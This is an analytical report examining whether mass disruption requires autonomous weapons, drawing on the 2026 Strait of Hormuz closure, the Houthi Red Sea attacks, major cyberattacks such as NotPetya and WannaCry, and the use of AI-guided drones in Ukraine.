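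The halt in shipping accounts for more of the missing oil than damage on land. In April, about 12 million barrels a day of crude and refined fuel could not reach the market. Strikes had shut down 2.4 million barrels a day of refining capacity and cut Saudi Arabia's capacity to produce crude by about 600,000 barrels a day. Saudi engineers restored the main pipeline to the Red Sea within days. Most of the missing oil was still in the ground or in tanks, and producers had to close wells once the tanks were full. Kuwait's state oil company expected a full restart to take three to four months, so some of the loss would continue after the strait reopened.

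Reopening the strait won't by itself restore all of Qatar's gas production. The Center on Global Energy Policy estimates that the damage at Ras Laffan will halt as much as 17% of the country's liquefied gas production for three to five years.

IEA's *The Middle East and Global Energy Markets* notes that diesel became even scarcer because Ukrainian attacks, in a separate war, cut the output of Russian refineries. So a figure for the loss to the world economy covers much more than the attacks on ships, and Iran's mines and drones did not cause all of it.

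### Where the missing oil went

Oil shipments through the strait fell by 17 million barrels a day, but consumption did not have to fall by as much. In October, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published an account of the adjustment. According to Business Today (2026), producers outside the Gulf added 2 million barrels a day and inventories supplied another 4 million. Demand still had to fall by about 5 million barrels a day in the second quarter.

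Those three figures add up to 11 million of the original 20 million barrels a day. The IEA's figures roughly account for the rest. Some oil still got through the strait, and Saudi Arabia sent about 3 million more barrels a day by pipeline to its Red Sea port of Yanbu. The world had also been heading for a surplus of 3.7 million barrels a day in 2026, which would otherwise have gone into storage.

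| How the market made up for 20 million barrels a day | Million barrels a day | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Oil that still passed through the strait | 2.7 | IEA |
| Extra Saudi exports from Yanbu | 3 | IEA |
| Surplus expected before the war | 3.7 | IEA |
| Extra production outside the Gulf | 2 | IMF |
| Oil taken out of storage | 4 | IMF |
| Lower demand | 5 | IMF |

The total is 20.4 million, which is close enough given that the figures cover slightly different months. About a quarter of the oil had no substitute, and high prices forced people and businesses to do without it. The burden fell most heavily on Asia, which had bought about 80% of the oil that went through the strait.

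Luck played a large part in limiting the shortage. China had spent months filling its tanks, so it could cut its crude imports by 4.6 million barrels a day between February and May. On 11 March, IEA members agreed to release 400 million barrels from emergency stocks, their largest release ever, but that equals only 20 days of the strait's normal oil traffic. Demand would have had to fall much further if the same attack had come when supply was tight and stocks were low.

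These reserves are also running down. Eastern Eye's *IMF warns global economy could hit its limits as oil reserves dwindle* (2026) reports that the American strategic reserve has fallen to its lowest level since 1982. The IMF warned in October that the world economy could soon "test the limits of resilience". Lower demand doesn't get used up the way reserves do. In November, the IEA expected a small oil surplus in the last quarter of the year, partly because high prices had led people to use less fuel.

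### Gulf economies, food and water

The damage was much worse near the strait than the world average suggests. In its October forecasts, the IMF expected Kuwait's economy to shrink by 16.7% in 2026, Iraq's by 16%, Qatar's by 15.6% and Bahrain's by 11.3%, as The National (2026) reports. For comparison, the US economy shrank by about 13% in 1932, its worst year of the Great Depression. The IMF expected Iran's economy to shrink by 7.6%, which it attributed partly to the blockade and tighter sanctions.

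Pipelines explain much of the difference between neighbours. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates can send some of their oil overland to ports beyond the strait, and the IMF expects their economies to shrink by only 3.3% and 3.9%, respectively. Kuwait has no such route. Its oil revenue fell by 73% in March, and Iraq's by 76%, according to Connelly. Qatar would need both new pipelines and another liquefaction plant in a neighbouring country to export its gas by another route. Buyers fared better because extra production elsewhere replaced about three-quarters of the missing Gulf gas.

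A fertiliser shortage could spread the harm beyond the energy market. More than 30% of the world's trade in urea, a common nitrogen fertiliser, normally passes through the strait, along with about 20% of the trade in ammonia and phosphate. Farmers who can't afford enough fertiliser at planting time harvest less months later, so food prices may rise even after ships return. The IMF expects fertiliser prices to rise by 10% in 2026 and food prices by 5%, according to IANS's *IMF sees oil at $95.74 in 2026* (2026).

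According to The Nation's *IMF* (2026), the head of the IMF said in April that the war had left another 45 million people without secure access to food. That figure includes people who skip meals or eat poorly as well as people who starve, so it isn't an estimate of deaths. But if about one in 45 of them died as a result, the toll would reach the one million in Maas and colleagues' definition. Hunger is thus a more plausible cause of a million deaths than the strikes themselves, although the forecasts don't show that this is happening.

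The loss of drinking water is a more local danger. Kuwait, Qatar and Bahrain get most of their drinking water from desalination plants, which need clean seawater and a lot of energy. A strike on the plants or their power supply could leave cities short of water within days, and a large oil spill could force the plants to stop. Orbital Risk Intelligence, a marine security firm, warns that the threats to tugs make pollution and the total loss of ships more likely. On 2 December, the chief of staff of Iran's armed forces said that Iran would target energy infrastructure across the region if anyone attacked its own.

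### How far from 10 trillion dollars?

A rough estimate of the economic cost to the world, based on the IMF's forecasts, is 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points of growth in 2026. Before the war, the IMF had planned to forecast world growth of 3.4% for the year, according to its chief economist at the time (Gourinchas, 2026, *War Darkens Global Economic Outlook and Reshapes Policy Priorities*). It forecast 3.1% in April, 3.0% in July and 3.1% in October.

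The world economy produces about 120 trillion dollars a year at market exchange rates, so the lost output is 360 to 480 billion dollars. That is about 4% to 5% of Bostrom and Cirkovic's 10 trillion, and several times the 100 billion that counted as catastrophic in Saeri and colleagues' study. The conversion is crude because the IMF adjusts for what money buys in each country, which gives poorer countries more weight. Measured that way, the world economy produces roughly 200 trillion dollars a year and the loss is 600 to 800 billion.

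These figures probably understate the harm, because unexpectedly strong investment in AI data centres and equipment offset some of it in 2026. The IMF's chief economist, Silvana Tenreyro, describes the 3.1% forecast as the net result of the war and the AI boom.

The forecast of 3.4% already assumed that the technology boom would continue, according to Business Day's *IMF warns of potential global recession if Iran war worsens* (2026), so only the part of the boom that the IMF did not foresee distorts the comparison. If that part added 0.3 points to growth, the war reduced growth by at least 0.6 points, or about 720 billion dollars. The 0.3 is illustrative, but even if the true figure were several times as large, the loss would be far below 10 trillion dollars.

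The IMF has also made an estimate that doesn't depend on the old forecast. It calculates that the loss of oil through the strait would have reduced world growth by 0.9 percentage points if nobody had adjusted supply, and that the actual reduction was about 0.3 points. That is roughly $1.1 trillion without the adjustments and $360 billion with them. These figures leave out the loss of gas and the damage to plants, so they too are low.

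A longer and deeper crisis could come much closer to meeting Bostrom and Cirkovic's definition. In April the IMF described a severe scenario in which energy shortages continued into 2027, investors became fearful and the world economy grew by only 2% in both 2026 and 2027. Before the war, the IMF had expected growth of 3.2% in 2027. Output would have been about 1.4% below the pre-war forecast in 2026 and 2.6% below it in 2027, a combined loss of almost 5 trillion dollars. If output had stayed 2.6% below the forecast, the total loss would have passed 10 trillion dollars during 2029. The definition sets no time limit, so a blocked chokepoint could in principle meet it through years of lost growth.

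That did not happen in 2026. Assuming that the strait begins to reopen in March, the IMF expects growth of 3.4% in 2027, which would make up some of the lost ground.

### The Red Sea

The Houthis had already shown that a weaker attacker can drive much of the traffic out of a shipping lane. From November 2023, they attacked more than 100 merchant ships in and around the Red Sea with missiles, drones and remotely controlled boats, and sank four. Most large container lines sent their ships round southern Africa instead, which adds about ten days to a voyage between Asia and Europe. Egypt lost around 7 billion dollars in Suez Canal fees in 2024. In April 2026, traffic through Bab el-Mandeb, the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea, was still about half its 2023 level, although the attacks had stopped for months at a time.

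The Houthis are not a state, but they control much of Yemen's Red Sea coast and have received weapons from Iran. They did not need autonomous weapons, because piloted and preset ones frightened off enough ships. The harm to world trade was smaller than at Hormuz, mainly because the ships could take another route, though their cargo arrived late and cost more to carry. By contrast, oil from Kuwait can leave the Gulf by sea only through Hormuz.

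In 2026 the Strait of Hormuz and Bab el-Mandeb became linked. The Saudi pipeline that avoids Hormuz ends at Yanbu, on the Red Sea, and tankers from there to Asia normally leave through Bab el-Mandeb, within reach of the Houthis. In July the IEA warned of threats to Bab el-Mandeb, and in October the Houthis stepped up attacks on Saudi Arabia. If they closed the strait, Saudi oil could still go north through Egypt and around Africa, but it would reach Asia weeks later.

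## How much disruption have cyberattacks caused without AI?

Long before AI models could plan an intrusion, hackers had blacked out towns, disrupted hospitals and stopped car factories from far away. They didn't need the long coastline and large arsenal that Iran needed to keep ships out of the Strait of Hormuz. The costliest recent attack that people directed themselves did about 3 billion dollars of damage, while a 2017 worm, which spread by itself, did about 10 billion. So the claim that attackers don't need autonomy depends partly on whether a worm counts as autonomous.

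### Two blackouts in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, hackers disconnected about 30 electrical substations in western Ukraine, cutting power to 230,000 people for up to six hours. *The Subversive Trilemma*, Maschmeyer's study of five cyber operations attributed to Russia, reports that the hackers had prepared for 19 months and entered the commands by hand. Engineers ended the blackout by switching to manual control.

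The same group spent another year preparing an attack on Kyiv. Shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016, its software switched off a substation, cutting as much power as about 600,000 Ukrainian households normally use. Engineers restored power in 75 minutes. Another part of the software could in theory have damaged equipment and caused an outage of several days, but it failed because the hackers made a mistake.

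People chose the substation and wrote the malware's steps before the 2016 attack on Ukraine's grid began, so the malware was automated rather than autonomous, although Nayak and colleagues count it as an autonomous weapon. Automating the last stage doesn't seem to have helped the attackers much, since they prepared for longer than they had for the 2015 attack and caused a shorter blackout. Two attacks are too few to tell whether that is typical, and the second blackout may have been shorter partly because engineers had learned from the first. Both outages were small compared with the blackouts that Russian missiles and drones have caused since 2022.

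### Fuel, prescriptions and cars

Criminals carry out most disruptive cyberattacks using ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In May 2021, a group called DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The attack hit the company's business computers, and the company shut the pipeline for five days as a precaution. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and more than 10,000 petrol stations ran out of fuel. As at Gatwick, much of the harm came from people's caution and fear. Colonial paid a ransom of 4.4 million dollars, and the US government recovered about half of it.

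Change Healthcare passes prescriptions and bills between American doctors, pharmacies and insurers, handling about 15 billion transactions a year. After a ransomware attack in February 2024, its owner, UnitedHealth, disconnected Change Healthcare's systems. Most pharmacies could process insurance claims again after about two weeks, but many hospitals waited much longer for payments. In a survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals by their trade association, 94% reported financial harm and 74% said the attack had directly affected patient care. UnitedHealth paid a ransom of $22 million and estimated that the attack cost it about $3.1 billion that year.

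The British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped production for more than five weeks after a cyberattack at the end of August 2025. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that assesses such incidents, estimated the cost to the country at £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion). It counted more than 5,000 affected organisations, including parts suppliers that had no buyer during the shutdown.

Nothing in the public record suggests that software chose any of these three companies. Nayak and colleagues call the Colonial attack "plausibly autonomous" but give no evidence. They leave it off their list only because criminals, not a state, carried it out. The replacement test gives the same result here as for the Berlin fires, because people directed the attacks and there is no autonomous part to replace.

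### WannaCry and NotPetya

WannaCry, which the American and British governments blamed on North Korea, was ransomware that spread as a worm. Starting on 12 May 2017, it affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services in England's National Health Service (NHS). Of those, 34 were locked out of infected devices. The other 46 included trusts that had shut down their email and other systems as a precaution.

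The disruption lasted a week. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and five hospital trusts had to send some emergency patients elsewhere. It could have been worse had a security researcher not found a way, on the first evening, to stop the worm from locking computers. The health department later put the cost to the NHS at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide cost range from about $4 billion to the roughly $8 billion that Eling cites in *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*.

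NotPetya followed in June. It first infected customers of a Ukrainian accounting program, then copied itself across company networks and destroyed the data it reached. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying could not recover the data. Maschmeyer cites an estimate that it disabled 500,000 computers in Ukraine alone, and says that it reduced the country's economic output that year by about 0.5%. It also hit organisations in 64 other countries. Fortune (2018) reported that the US and British governments blamed Russia.

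The shipping company Maersk had to replace tens of thousands of computers after a cyberattack. The attack disrupted its operations for two weeks and cost it up to $300 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017). The drug company Merck stopped production and had to borrow vaccines from the US emergency stockpile, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Year in Review* notes. Merck was still restoring operations in late July, SecurityWeek reported.

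Nobody knows what NotPetya cost in total. An early estimate in Fortune (2017) was $850 million, which was too low, because six of the largest victims later reported combined losses of about $2.3 billion. The usual figure of $10 billion comes from the White House. Johansmeyer (2026) accepts that figure in *Rewriting History*, a study of the costs of major cyber incidents, but says it became standard partly because the press kept using it. Researchers at the RAND Corporation gave a range of $3 billion to $57 billion.

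### An accident on 8.5 million computers

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update. Microsoft estimated that it crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled more than 5,000 flights that day, and hospitals, banks and broadcasters lost systems too. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand, which took days. Cost estimates range from 1 billion to 5.4 billion dollars, and the highest covers only the largest American companies.

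The update disabled more than 40 times as many computers as WannaCry without copying itself from one to another. It was sent directly to customers, so its reach depended on how many organisations had bought the same product. An attacker who controlled such a supplier could also reach millions of computers without a worm. Russian spies did something similar in 2020 through the software company SolarWinds. According to Healey's *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer’s “Subversion Trilemma”* (2022), they gained access to 18,000 organisations and exploited just over a hundred.

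| Case | Reach | Main service back after | Estimated cost | What determined the victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Ukraine, 2015 | 230,000 people | 6 hours | No figure | People's choice |
| Kyiv, 2016 | Power for about 600,000 households | 75 minutes | No figure | People's choice, in a preset program |
| WannaCry, 2017 | 200,000 computers | 1 week in the NHS | 4 to 8 billion dollars | Self-copying |
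| NotPetya, 2017 | Organisations in 65 countries | 2 weeks at Maersk, longer at Merck | About 10 billion dollars | Self-copying, from one firm's customers |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | 45% of East Coast fuel | 5 days | No total; ransom of 4.4 million dollars | People's choice |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Pharmacies and hospitals across the US | 2 weeks for most pharmacies | 3.1 billion dollars to its owner | People's choice |
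| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | More than 5,000 organisations | Over 5 weeks | 2.5 billion dollars | People's choice |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 (accident) | 8.5 million computers | Days | 1 to 5.4 billion dollars | A customer list |

### Were the worms autonomous?

A worm searches for computers it can reach and tries to copy itself onto them. Each new copy runs the same instructions, including the search for more computers to infect.

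This could be called autonomy because no person approves any of the victims. Nayak and colleagues score how predictable past attacks were to the attacker, from 0 (the attacker can't tell what the weapon will hit) to 1 (the attacker could list every target in advance). They give WannaCry 0.10 and NotPetya 0.15. The scores are illustrative, but NotPetya's makers clearly had no such list, since the worm also hit Rosneft, Russia's state oil company.

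The same fact can support the opposite view, that a worm doesn't choose its targets. Choosing a target seems to involve passing over others, but a worm infects everything it can. On this view, a worm resembles a simple contact mine. A self-targeting drone is different because it ignores objects that don't match its target description, even though it could hit them.

The disagreement is about whether "any computer with this flaw" describes a target or only the conditions under which the weapon works. For WannaCry, it looks more like a description of the conditions. The National Audit Office says that the NHS was not the specific target, and all the NHS organisations that the worm infected had failed to update or replace old software. Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges around 2010, was more selective. It spread widely but did its damage only where it found a particular arrangement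 of industrial equipment, so it selected within a category, as a self-targeting drone does.

WannaCry and NotPetya each did much the same thing to every computer they infected, so they don't seem to meet the full definition of an autonomous cyber weapon that Nayak and colleagues use. That definition also requires the weapon to choose among actions, such as stealing data, disrupting a system or destroying it. The paper lists self-replication as one way such a weapon can operate, but a program can copy itself without being able to choose among actions.

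The paper still lists the worms because it uses a looser test than its definition, excluding only cases in which a person authorised each action against each target. That test excludes the SolarWinds operation and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid. It includes worms because nobody authorises their actions one by one, even though their makers chose all of those actions in advance. The definition and the test both exclude attacks that people direct and include AI agents that make their own plans, but only the test includes programs with fixed instructions.

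If choosing either targets or actions is enough for autonomy, one can reasonably call the two worms autonomous in a limited sense, because they chose their targets, though not their actions. They then can't show that attackers manage without autonomy. Attacks that people directed, such as those on Change Healthcare, Jaguar Land Rover and the Ukrainian grid in 2015, are still enough to show that mass disruption doesn't strictly require it. But none of them cost as much as NotPetya, so by this definition autonomous weapons would have caused the largest recent losses from cyberattacks.

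If worms are merely automated, every case in the table, with losses of up to about $10 billion, supports the claim that mass disruption doesn't require autonomy. These worms contained no AI, so the attackers didn't need it, even if worms count as autonomous.

The replacement test is more useful than the label. If a skilled person needed one hour to break into each of WannaCry's 200,000 computers, breaking into them all in one eight-hour day would take 25,000 such people, more than almost any state could assemble. Preset instructions could replace self-copying more easily than people could. In the CrowdStrike accident, software sent to a fixed list of customers disabled far more computers than WannaCry did. Self-copying therefore isn't strictly necessary for an attack of that size, but an attacker who doesn't control a major supplier may well need it.

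In October 2017, the group behind NotPetya released BadRabbit, which used largely the same code but hit only about 200 targets. Maschmeyer reports that BadRabbit reached many victims by tricking people into installing it, while the hackers already had access to the networks of the infrastructure operators it hit in Ukraine. The comparison with NotPetya is rough, because BadRabbit could still spread within a local network and the group seems to have wanted a smaller attack. But it suggests that NotPetya became so large more because of how it spread than because of the rest of its code.

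### Has there ever been a cyber catastrophe?

Some researchers think fears of cyberattacks are exaggerated. In *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe* (2020), James Lewis of CSIS, a research institute in Washington, argued that experts had been predicting a catastrophic cyberattack since the mid-1990s and that none had happened. By catastrophe he meant mass casualties and destruction, so NotPetya does not contradict his claim. He gave three main reasons: most groups lack the skill to cause physical damage, the few states that have it fear retaliation, and modern economies recover faster than planners expect. He noted that Allied bombing in the Second World War damaged German morale and production less than its planners had hoped.

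Evidence contradicts two of Lewis's supporting claims. He wrote that no one had ever died from a cyberattack. Researchers at the University of Minnesota have since estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed 42 to 67 elderly or disabled patients between 2016 and 2021. In 2025, a London hospital trust said that a long wait for a blood test during a cyberattack had contributed to a patient's death. Lewis also wrote that nobody died in the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern US, but a 2012 study found about 90 more deaths than usual in New York City alone. These numbers are tiny beside one million, so they don't change his main conclusion. But deaths from lost services are easy to miss, because doctors record the illness as the cause.

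Control Global's *A critical look at the CSIS Report “Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe”* (2020) makes the stronger objection that peacetime attacks are a poor guide to what states would do in a war, and that Russia and China have already placed malicious software in the American grid. Fear of retaliation restrains a state much less once it is fighting.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine has since provided a partial test of Lewis's argument. Defenders stopped an attempt to cut off electricity there in April 2022. But that October, hackers caused a power cut while Russia was also firing missiles at the grid, as the security company Mandiant reported a year later. In December 2023, an attack on Ukraine's largest mobile network, Kyivstar, left about 24 million customers without service for days. The Kyivstar attack caused mass disruption on a national scale, more than Lewis's argument would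 suggest. But Russia's missiles did far more lasting damage than its hackers. A war between the United States and China could go differently, but there is no evidence from such a war.

### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer argues that these results are modest because hackers have to work secretly inside systems that someone else built and can repair. In his account, this forces them to trade off how soon an operation takes effect, how much harm it does, and how well they control it. A gain in one tends to reduce the other two. Harm depends on the number of targets and the severity of the damage to each.

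NotPetya spread very widely after only about six months of preparation, but its makers lost control of it. It damaged Russian companies and led to American sanctions. BadRabbit took twice as long to prepare and stayed under control, but did little harm. The attack on Kyiv was meant to cause severe damage, but it took 31 months to prepare and mostly failed. The cases fit the theory well, but there are only five, all from one conflict.

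Healey replies that Maschmeyer gives too little weight to attacks that reach thousands of victims through one operation. Healey adds that many smaller attacks can add up, and that states may take greater risks when more is at stake. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, answers that greater scale raises the risk of losing control. He asks what a state would gain from shutting down the internet, apart from mayhem.

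Maschmeyer's theory explains why cyberattacks rarely help states achieve their political aims. It applies less well to attackers who want mass disruption, because an attacker who doesn't care who gets hurt can give up control and keep speed and scale, as NotPetya's makers did by accident. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect that disruption will stay small.

The limit on the speed of cyberattacks may not be fixed either. An article in War on the Rocks attributes US Cyber Command's slowness to its being organised for patient spying, not to the technology. If AI agents could do the preparation, an attack that took 31 months might take much less time.

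### What 24 incidents cost

Johansmeyer lists 24 cyber incidents since 1998 that each hit many victims and cost at least 800 million dollars in 2025 money. He calls them catastrophes in the insurance sense. He explains in his slides for Columbia University's *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* (2026) that such an event needn't change society, and that about 70 property catastrophes happen in the United States every year. By his figures, the cyber incidents cost about 356 billion dollars in total over 27 years, while natural disasters cost 320 billion in 2024 alone.

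The two largest losses on the list, about 73 billion dollars each, were caused by the worms SoBig in 2003 and MyDoom in 2004. Both are below the 100 billion dollars that Saeri and colleagues counted as catastrophic, and all the losses on the list add up to less than 4% of Bostrom and Cirkovic's threshold of 10 trillion dollars. About 82% of the losses came before 2005. Johansmeyer concludes that defences have improved and that economies can absorb such attacks. In *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes*, he attributes only about 40 billion dollars of the total to states.

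He acknowledges that the data are poor. Many figures come from popular articles that list the worst computer viruses, and several of the largest rely on mi2g, a firm that other experts accused of exaggerating. If the early figures are too high, the total is even smaller, which supports his argument that cyberattacks are manageable. But the decline since 2004 would also be smaller than it appears.

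Some recent figures look too low. He puts the loss from the Change Healthcare attack at 1.6 billion dollars, about half of what its owner later reported. His figures for the four events of 2023 and 2024 total 5.3 billion, although he had told War on the Rocks that they cost 8 to 10 billion. He also wrote in The Loop's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* that recent events were becoming more serious but were still manageable. The list also leaves out attacks on a single victim, so it would exclude the one on Jaguar Land Rover, even though that attack caused losses at thousands of other firms.

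### Dependence on a few suppliers

A better reply to Johansmeyer is that past losses are a weak guide to future ones if single failures are becoming more damaging. Three American companies now sell roughly 60% of the world's cloud computing. Businesses that rely on the same supplier all stop at once when it fails, so they can't easily cover for one another.

Insurers have tried to model how much a major cyberattack could cost. Fortune (2017) described a scenario by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the modelling firm Cyence with losses of up to 121 billion dollars. *Concerted Global Cyber Attack Could Disrupt Global Economy*, from the University of Delaware, describes an imaginary ransomware outbreak that hits 600,000 businesses within 24 hours and costs almost 200 billion. The largest of these figures comes from a scenario Lloyd's published in 2023, in which an attack on the global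 financial system costs 3.5 trillion dollars over five years, still only about a third of 10 trillion. Johansmeyer doubts such figures because they extrapolate so far from so little data.

The CrowdStrike accident showed that one supplier's mistake can disable 8.5 million computers, but also that people can recover quickly when their data are intact. An attack that destroyed the data on those computers would be much worse. NotPetya cost about 20,000 dollars for each of the 500,000 computers it is thought to have disabled in Ukraine. At that rate, an attack on 8.5 million computers would cost about 170 billion dollars.

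This figure is very rough. NotPetya also disabled computers outside Ukraine, so the true cost per computer was lower, but a larger attack might cost more per computer if it left too few technicians to make repairs. A loss of 170 billion would be more than twice that of any incident on Johansmeyer's list, but less than 2% of 10 trillion. The attack would not require autonomy, since the software would go to an existing list of customers.

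## What does autonomy add to a drone attack?

Faulty software can reach millions of computers through one supplier at almost no extra cost per computer, but an attack drone usually destroys itself on a single target. Hitting a thousand places therefore takes at least a thousand drones, a way to get them within range and past the defences, and often a pilot for each one. Autonomy eases some of these limits, but simpler methods also ease several of them.

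### What limits the size of an attack

| Limit | Ways to ease it without autonomy | What autonomy adds |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weapons | Money and factories | No extra drones, though it may waste fewer |
| Number of pilots | Preset flight, if the targets stay still | Attacks on moving targets with few pilots |
| Control link | Preset flight, fibre-optic cable or terminal guidance | A search for targets with no link at all |
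| Range | More fuel, or a launch closer to the target | A search beyond the reach of the link |
| Surviving defences | Larger numbers, or pilots who dodge | Little so far, apart from resistance to jamming |
| Hitting the target | Practice and terminal guidance | A chance of finding a target that has moved since launch |
| Willingness to take part | Preset flight from far away | Nobody has to pick out a victim |

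The supply of drones is the firmest limit, because better software doesn't produce more of them. Ukraine built nearly two million drones in 2024, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The Ukrainian and Russian armies launch thousands at each other every day, according to Reuters' *Ukraine’s defence AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare* (2026).

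A drone's range depends on its fuel or battery and, if a person steers it by radio, on how far the signal carries. Hills and buildings can block the signal long before the battery runs out. A drone following a preset route doesn't need a signal, at least until the end of the flight. Ukraine's long-range Lyutyi drone has reportedly carried out up to 80% of the successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. One of its operators told CSIS about a target more than 1,250 km away. The drone could fly parts of the route by itself, but a person mostly steered the final approach. The campaign therefore used automation to reach distant targets and relied on people to hit them accurately, at least up to the end of 2024, when CSIS's evidence stops.

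Russia's Shahed drones used to fly without operators. Business Insider's *Russia Turning More Shaheds Into Operator-Guided Drones, Hunt Targets* (2026) reports that operators now steer a growing number of them remotely, which helps the drones evade interception and chase moving targets. Autonomy may eventually provide the same advantages, but it will also help the defenders. Ukraine is developing interceptors that guide themselves towards Shaheds, and its deputy defence minister said that some devices could already do part of this, according to the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*.

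Some pilots may refuse to attack a person they can see on the screen. Preset drones avoid that problem, just as self-targeting ones do.

### Five pilots and a hundred drones

Suppose an attacker has 100 drones and five pilots. Each pilot flies one drone at a time, and each flight takes half an hour. A drone that reaches a target hits it half the time, whether a pilot or software is steering, and the defenders shoot none down.

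The attacker first sends the drones against 100 buildings. The pilots make ten flights an hour and hit five buildings an hour, so they need ten hours to use all 100 drones and hit 50 buildings. If the attacker launches all the drones together, each with the coordinates of a different building, they hit 50 buildings in the first half hour.

Drones that choose their own targets do no better, and may do worse. If each one picks a building at random, some will pick the same building. The chance that a given drone doesn't hit a given building is 0.995, so the chance that none of the 100 hits it is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. On average, the drones hit only 39 different buildings. A swarm could avoid this overlap by dividing up the targets, but a person with a list of coordinates can do the same.

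The result is different if the targets are 100 lorries on a road and the drivers take cover after an hour. The pilots have time for ten flights and hit five lorries. Preset drones can only aim at points on the road. If each has a one in 50 chance of arriving when a lorry is there, the whole stock of drones hits about one lorry. Self-targeting drones hit 39, or 50 if they work as a swarm.

| Method | Buildings hit in the first hour | Lorries hit before they take cover |
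|---|---|---|
| Five pilots | 5 | 5 |
| Preset drones | 50 | 1 |
| Self-targeting drones, each choosing at random | 39 | 39 |
| Self-targeting swarm that shares out the targets | 50 | 50 |

Autonomy multiplies the damage to lorries by eight to ten, but against buildings it adds nothing to what preset coordinates already provide. An army with 50 pilots could also hit 50 lorries without autonomy, by making 100 flights in the hour. In this example, autonomy therefore replaces 45 extra pilots, whom a small group might not have.

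The least realistic assumption is that every method has the same hit rate. Pilots lose their signal, software makes mistakes, and evidence from Ukraine shows that hit rates vary enormously.

### Terminal guidance and fibre-optic cable

Most small attack drones in Ukraine rely on a radio link, which often fails near the target, where jamming is strongest. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen before the link fails, and the drone's computer follows the target's image the rest of the way.

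A reporter watched a test of such a drone for NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). The pilot locked on to a car moving along a dirt road and let go of the control stick, and the drone flew to the car by itself. Dozens of Ukrainian units use the software, which is made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law and controls the last 500 metres of the flight. Portable jammers typically work only within 200 to 300 metres, so a drone can lock on before it reaches the jammed area.

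CSIS's interviews suggest that drone strikes succeeded about 10% to 20% of the time without guidance and 70% to 80% with it. With guidance, attackers often needed only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Training also became shorter, because soldiers could learn to use the guidance in half an hour to a day.

These figures probably overstate how much the technology helps. They come from interviews with soldiers, officials and manufacturers, some of whom sell the equipment, rather than from a trial in which the same pilots attacked the same targets with and without it. Highly skilled pilots already hit 30% to 50% of the time, so guidance would at best multiply their success rate by about two and a half. A drone may also hit a tank without destroying it, because it struck the wrong part. People in the industry quoted in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*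 say that the software often still needs improvement and that its performance depends on battlefield conditions.

Even a much smaller gain would justify the price. The Fourth Law told CSIS that its module, a camera and a small computer with software, cost about 50 to 100 dollars. *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500* (Amir, 2026) describes a drone with terminal guidance that costs about 500 dollars and reportedly hit Russian supply lines 110 km away.

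Suppose an unguided drone costs 500 dollars and hits 15% of the time. Each hit then costs about 3,300 dollars in drones. If a 100-dollar module raises the hit rate to 75%, that cost falls to 800 dollars. At these rates, the five pilots in the example would hit seven or eight lorries in the hour instead of one or two. They would still make only ten flights, because a pilot has to find and mark each target.

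The biggest improvement reported from Ukraine has therefore come from software that leaves the choice of target to a person.

AI guidance has also spread quickly. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the number it built that year. The newsletter Trench Art dates large-scale use to 2025 for short-range drones and 2026 for those that fly further. By September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry was reporting ten times as many hits from AI-guided strikes as at the start of the year (*Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*). It gave no starting number, though, so these could still be a small share of all hits. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, writes that AI-guided drones remain a small fraction of the millions in use.

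Fibre-optic cable solves the jamming problem without any AI. The drone unwinds a thin glass fibre behind it, which carries video to the pilot and commands back. Because nothing travels by radio, a jammer has no signal to disrupt. The pilot can see the target until impact, and can change targets or call off the attack. The Jamaica Gleaner (2025) reported that by August 2025 such drones could strike up to 30 km from the front line.

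The cable adds weight and can snag or break, and every drone still needs a pilot. But an army with enough pilots can use it to attack moving vehicles under heavy jamming, as long as the pilots can get close enough. Jamming therefore makes autonomy necessary only when the targets are moving and lie beyond the reach of a cable or any other working link.

### How much do people still decide?

Pilots still flew most of Ukraine's drones in June 2026, according to Reuters, and the government's stated principle is that people make combat decisions. UA.News' *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module* describes a system, already on sale, that finds possible targets and draws a box around each one. Once the pilot confirms the attack, the drone flies to the target even if it loses contact.

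Removing the confirmation would be a small technical change, and Ukraine may already have tried it. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, says that ten drones with no link to an operator searched for and attacked Russian soldiers in mid-2024. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Ukraine has not confirmed this. According to Tom's Hardware, people later sent piloted drones to check the result, which was "a couple of soldiers, one truck". If the account is accurate, it shows that self-targeting drones could kill people in 2024, but not that they were better at it than piloted ones.

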